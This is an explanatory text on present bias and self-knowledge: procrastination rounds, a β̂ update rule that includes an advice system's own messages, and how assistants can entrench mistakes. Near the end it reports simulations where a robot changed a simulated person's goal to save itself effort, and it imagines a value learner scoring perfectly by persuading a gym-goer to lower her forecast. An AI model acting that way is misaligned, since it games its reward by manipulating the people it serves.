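|---|---|---|
| Fully naive | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 to 6, and 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 9 | 6 |
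| 3 | 1 to 3, 6 and 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 6 and 9 | 3 |

At first the person always expects to do the task tomorrow, so she leaves it until the deadline on day 9. In round 1 she expects to leave it until day 9 again, and because eight days is too long a delay, she does it at once. In round 2 she remembers that she would have done it on any of the first six days, so waiting until tomorrow seems safe. She keeps waiting until day 6, then does the task because she expects that she would otherwise leave it until the last day. After four rounds her expectations match her behaviour, and she does what a sophisticated person would do.

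Hu and Zhou prove that the number of rounds for a chore like this is

2(⌈n/ϱ⌉ − 1)

where n is the number of days, ϱ is the shortest delay she would refuse, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 2(9/3 − 1) = 4. A longer deadline takes more rounds.

In rounds 1 and 3 she does the chore on the first day, exactly as someone with no present bias would. In round 2 she puts it off for five days. A value learner that observed only one round could infer that she was perfectly patient or a serious procrastinator, depending on the round, though her β was 0.7 throughout.

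The procedure is mathematical. Hu and Zhou have not tried it on people, and it would be hard for people to follow. In round 1 the learner finishes the chore on day 1, so she never sees what she would have done on day 6, but she needs to know this in round 2. She also learns only how she handles this chore with this deadline. The procedure does not use her β̂, and if the deadline changed, she would have to start again or work out the new plan from what she had learned about herself.

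### When the system's own advice changes β̂

A system that gives advice becomes part of the evidence from which a person learns. Its messages therefore belong in the update rule:

β̂ₜ₊₁ = β̂ₜ + λ(xₜ/15 − β̂ₜ) + η(mₜ − β̂ₜ)

Here mₜ is the β that a message implies she has, and η is the weight she gives it, which is zero in months without a message. Suppose λ and η are both one third, and a message correctly implies that her β is 0.6. Her β̂ then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in one month. A system that left out its own message would infer that she had closed two thirds of the gap between β̂ and β unaided, and would predict that she will keep learning twice as fast as she does.

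The size of η probably depends on the message. In the gym experiment, a graph of past visits had no effect by itself, while a fuller message immediately lowered people's β̂. Nobody has measured how η changes when the same system sends advice every week for a year.

Reminders to go to the gym can instead raise β̂. If daily reminders increase the woman's attendance from 9 visits to 12 and she credits herself, she will conclude that her β is 12/15, or 0.8. When the reminders stop, she will forecast 12 visits but make only 9. The system would have helped her exercise but made her more naive about how often she goes without reminders.

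An assistant can also make a person's early mistake permanent. Chan and colleagues prove this for someone who tries an unfamiliar slot machine that is better than her usual one, has bad luck and goes back to the usual one. If the assistant copies whatever she has chosen most often, they may never try the better machine again. A system would make the same error if it saw the gym-goer choose a commitment after one bad month and committed her by default from then on.

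Some researchers now treat inferring people's values and influencing their behaviour as one problem. In an example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), a robot opens doors for someone in a maze while trying to work out where she wants to go. The doors it opens affect the path she takes, so it has to allow for this when it interprets her route. The method also covers cases where the two parties' goals partly differ, such as a car and a pedestrian. A gym's app might be another such case, because members who expect to come often are more willing to pay for a monthly contract.

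A system may change people's beliefs even if no one asked it to. In some of their simulations, Tian and colleagues rewarded a robot only for getting a task done with little intervention. The robot still put a lot of effort into changing the simulated person's goal at the start, because this saved it effort later. That robot had been told which goal was right, but a value learner doesn't know this, and the wrong reward could lead it to pursue the wrong goal. If its designers scored it on how closely the woman's attendance matched her forecasts, it could get a perfect score by persuading her to forecast 9 visits instead of 13.5, without getting her to go to the gym any more often.

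To separate its influence from what the woman learns by herself, the system could randomly choose which months to send messages in, and ask her for a forecast at the start and end of every month. Comparing the months with and without messages would give an estimate of η. The system should also leave some months free of reminders and commitments, so that both she and the system can see how often she goes without them. She would miss some visits in those months, so she should decide whether the knowledge is worth the missed visits.
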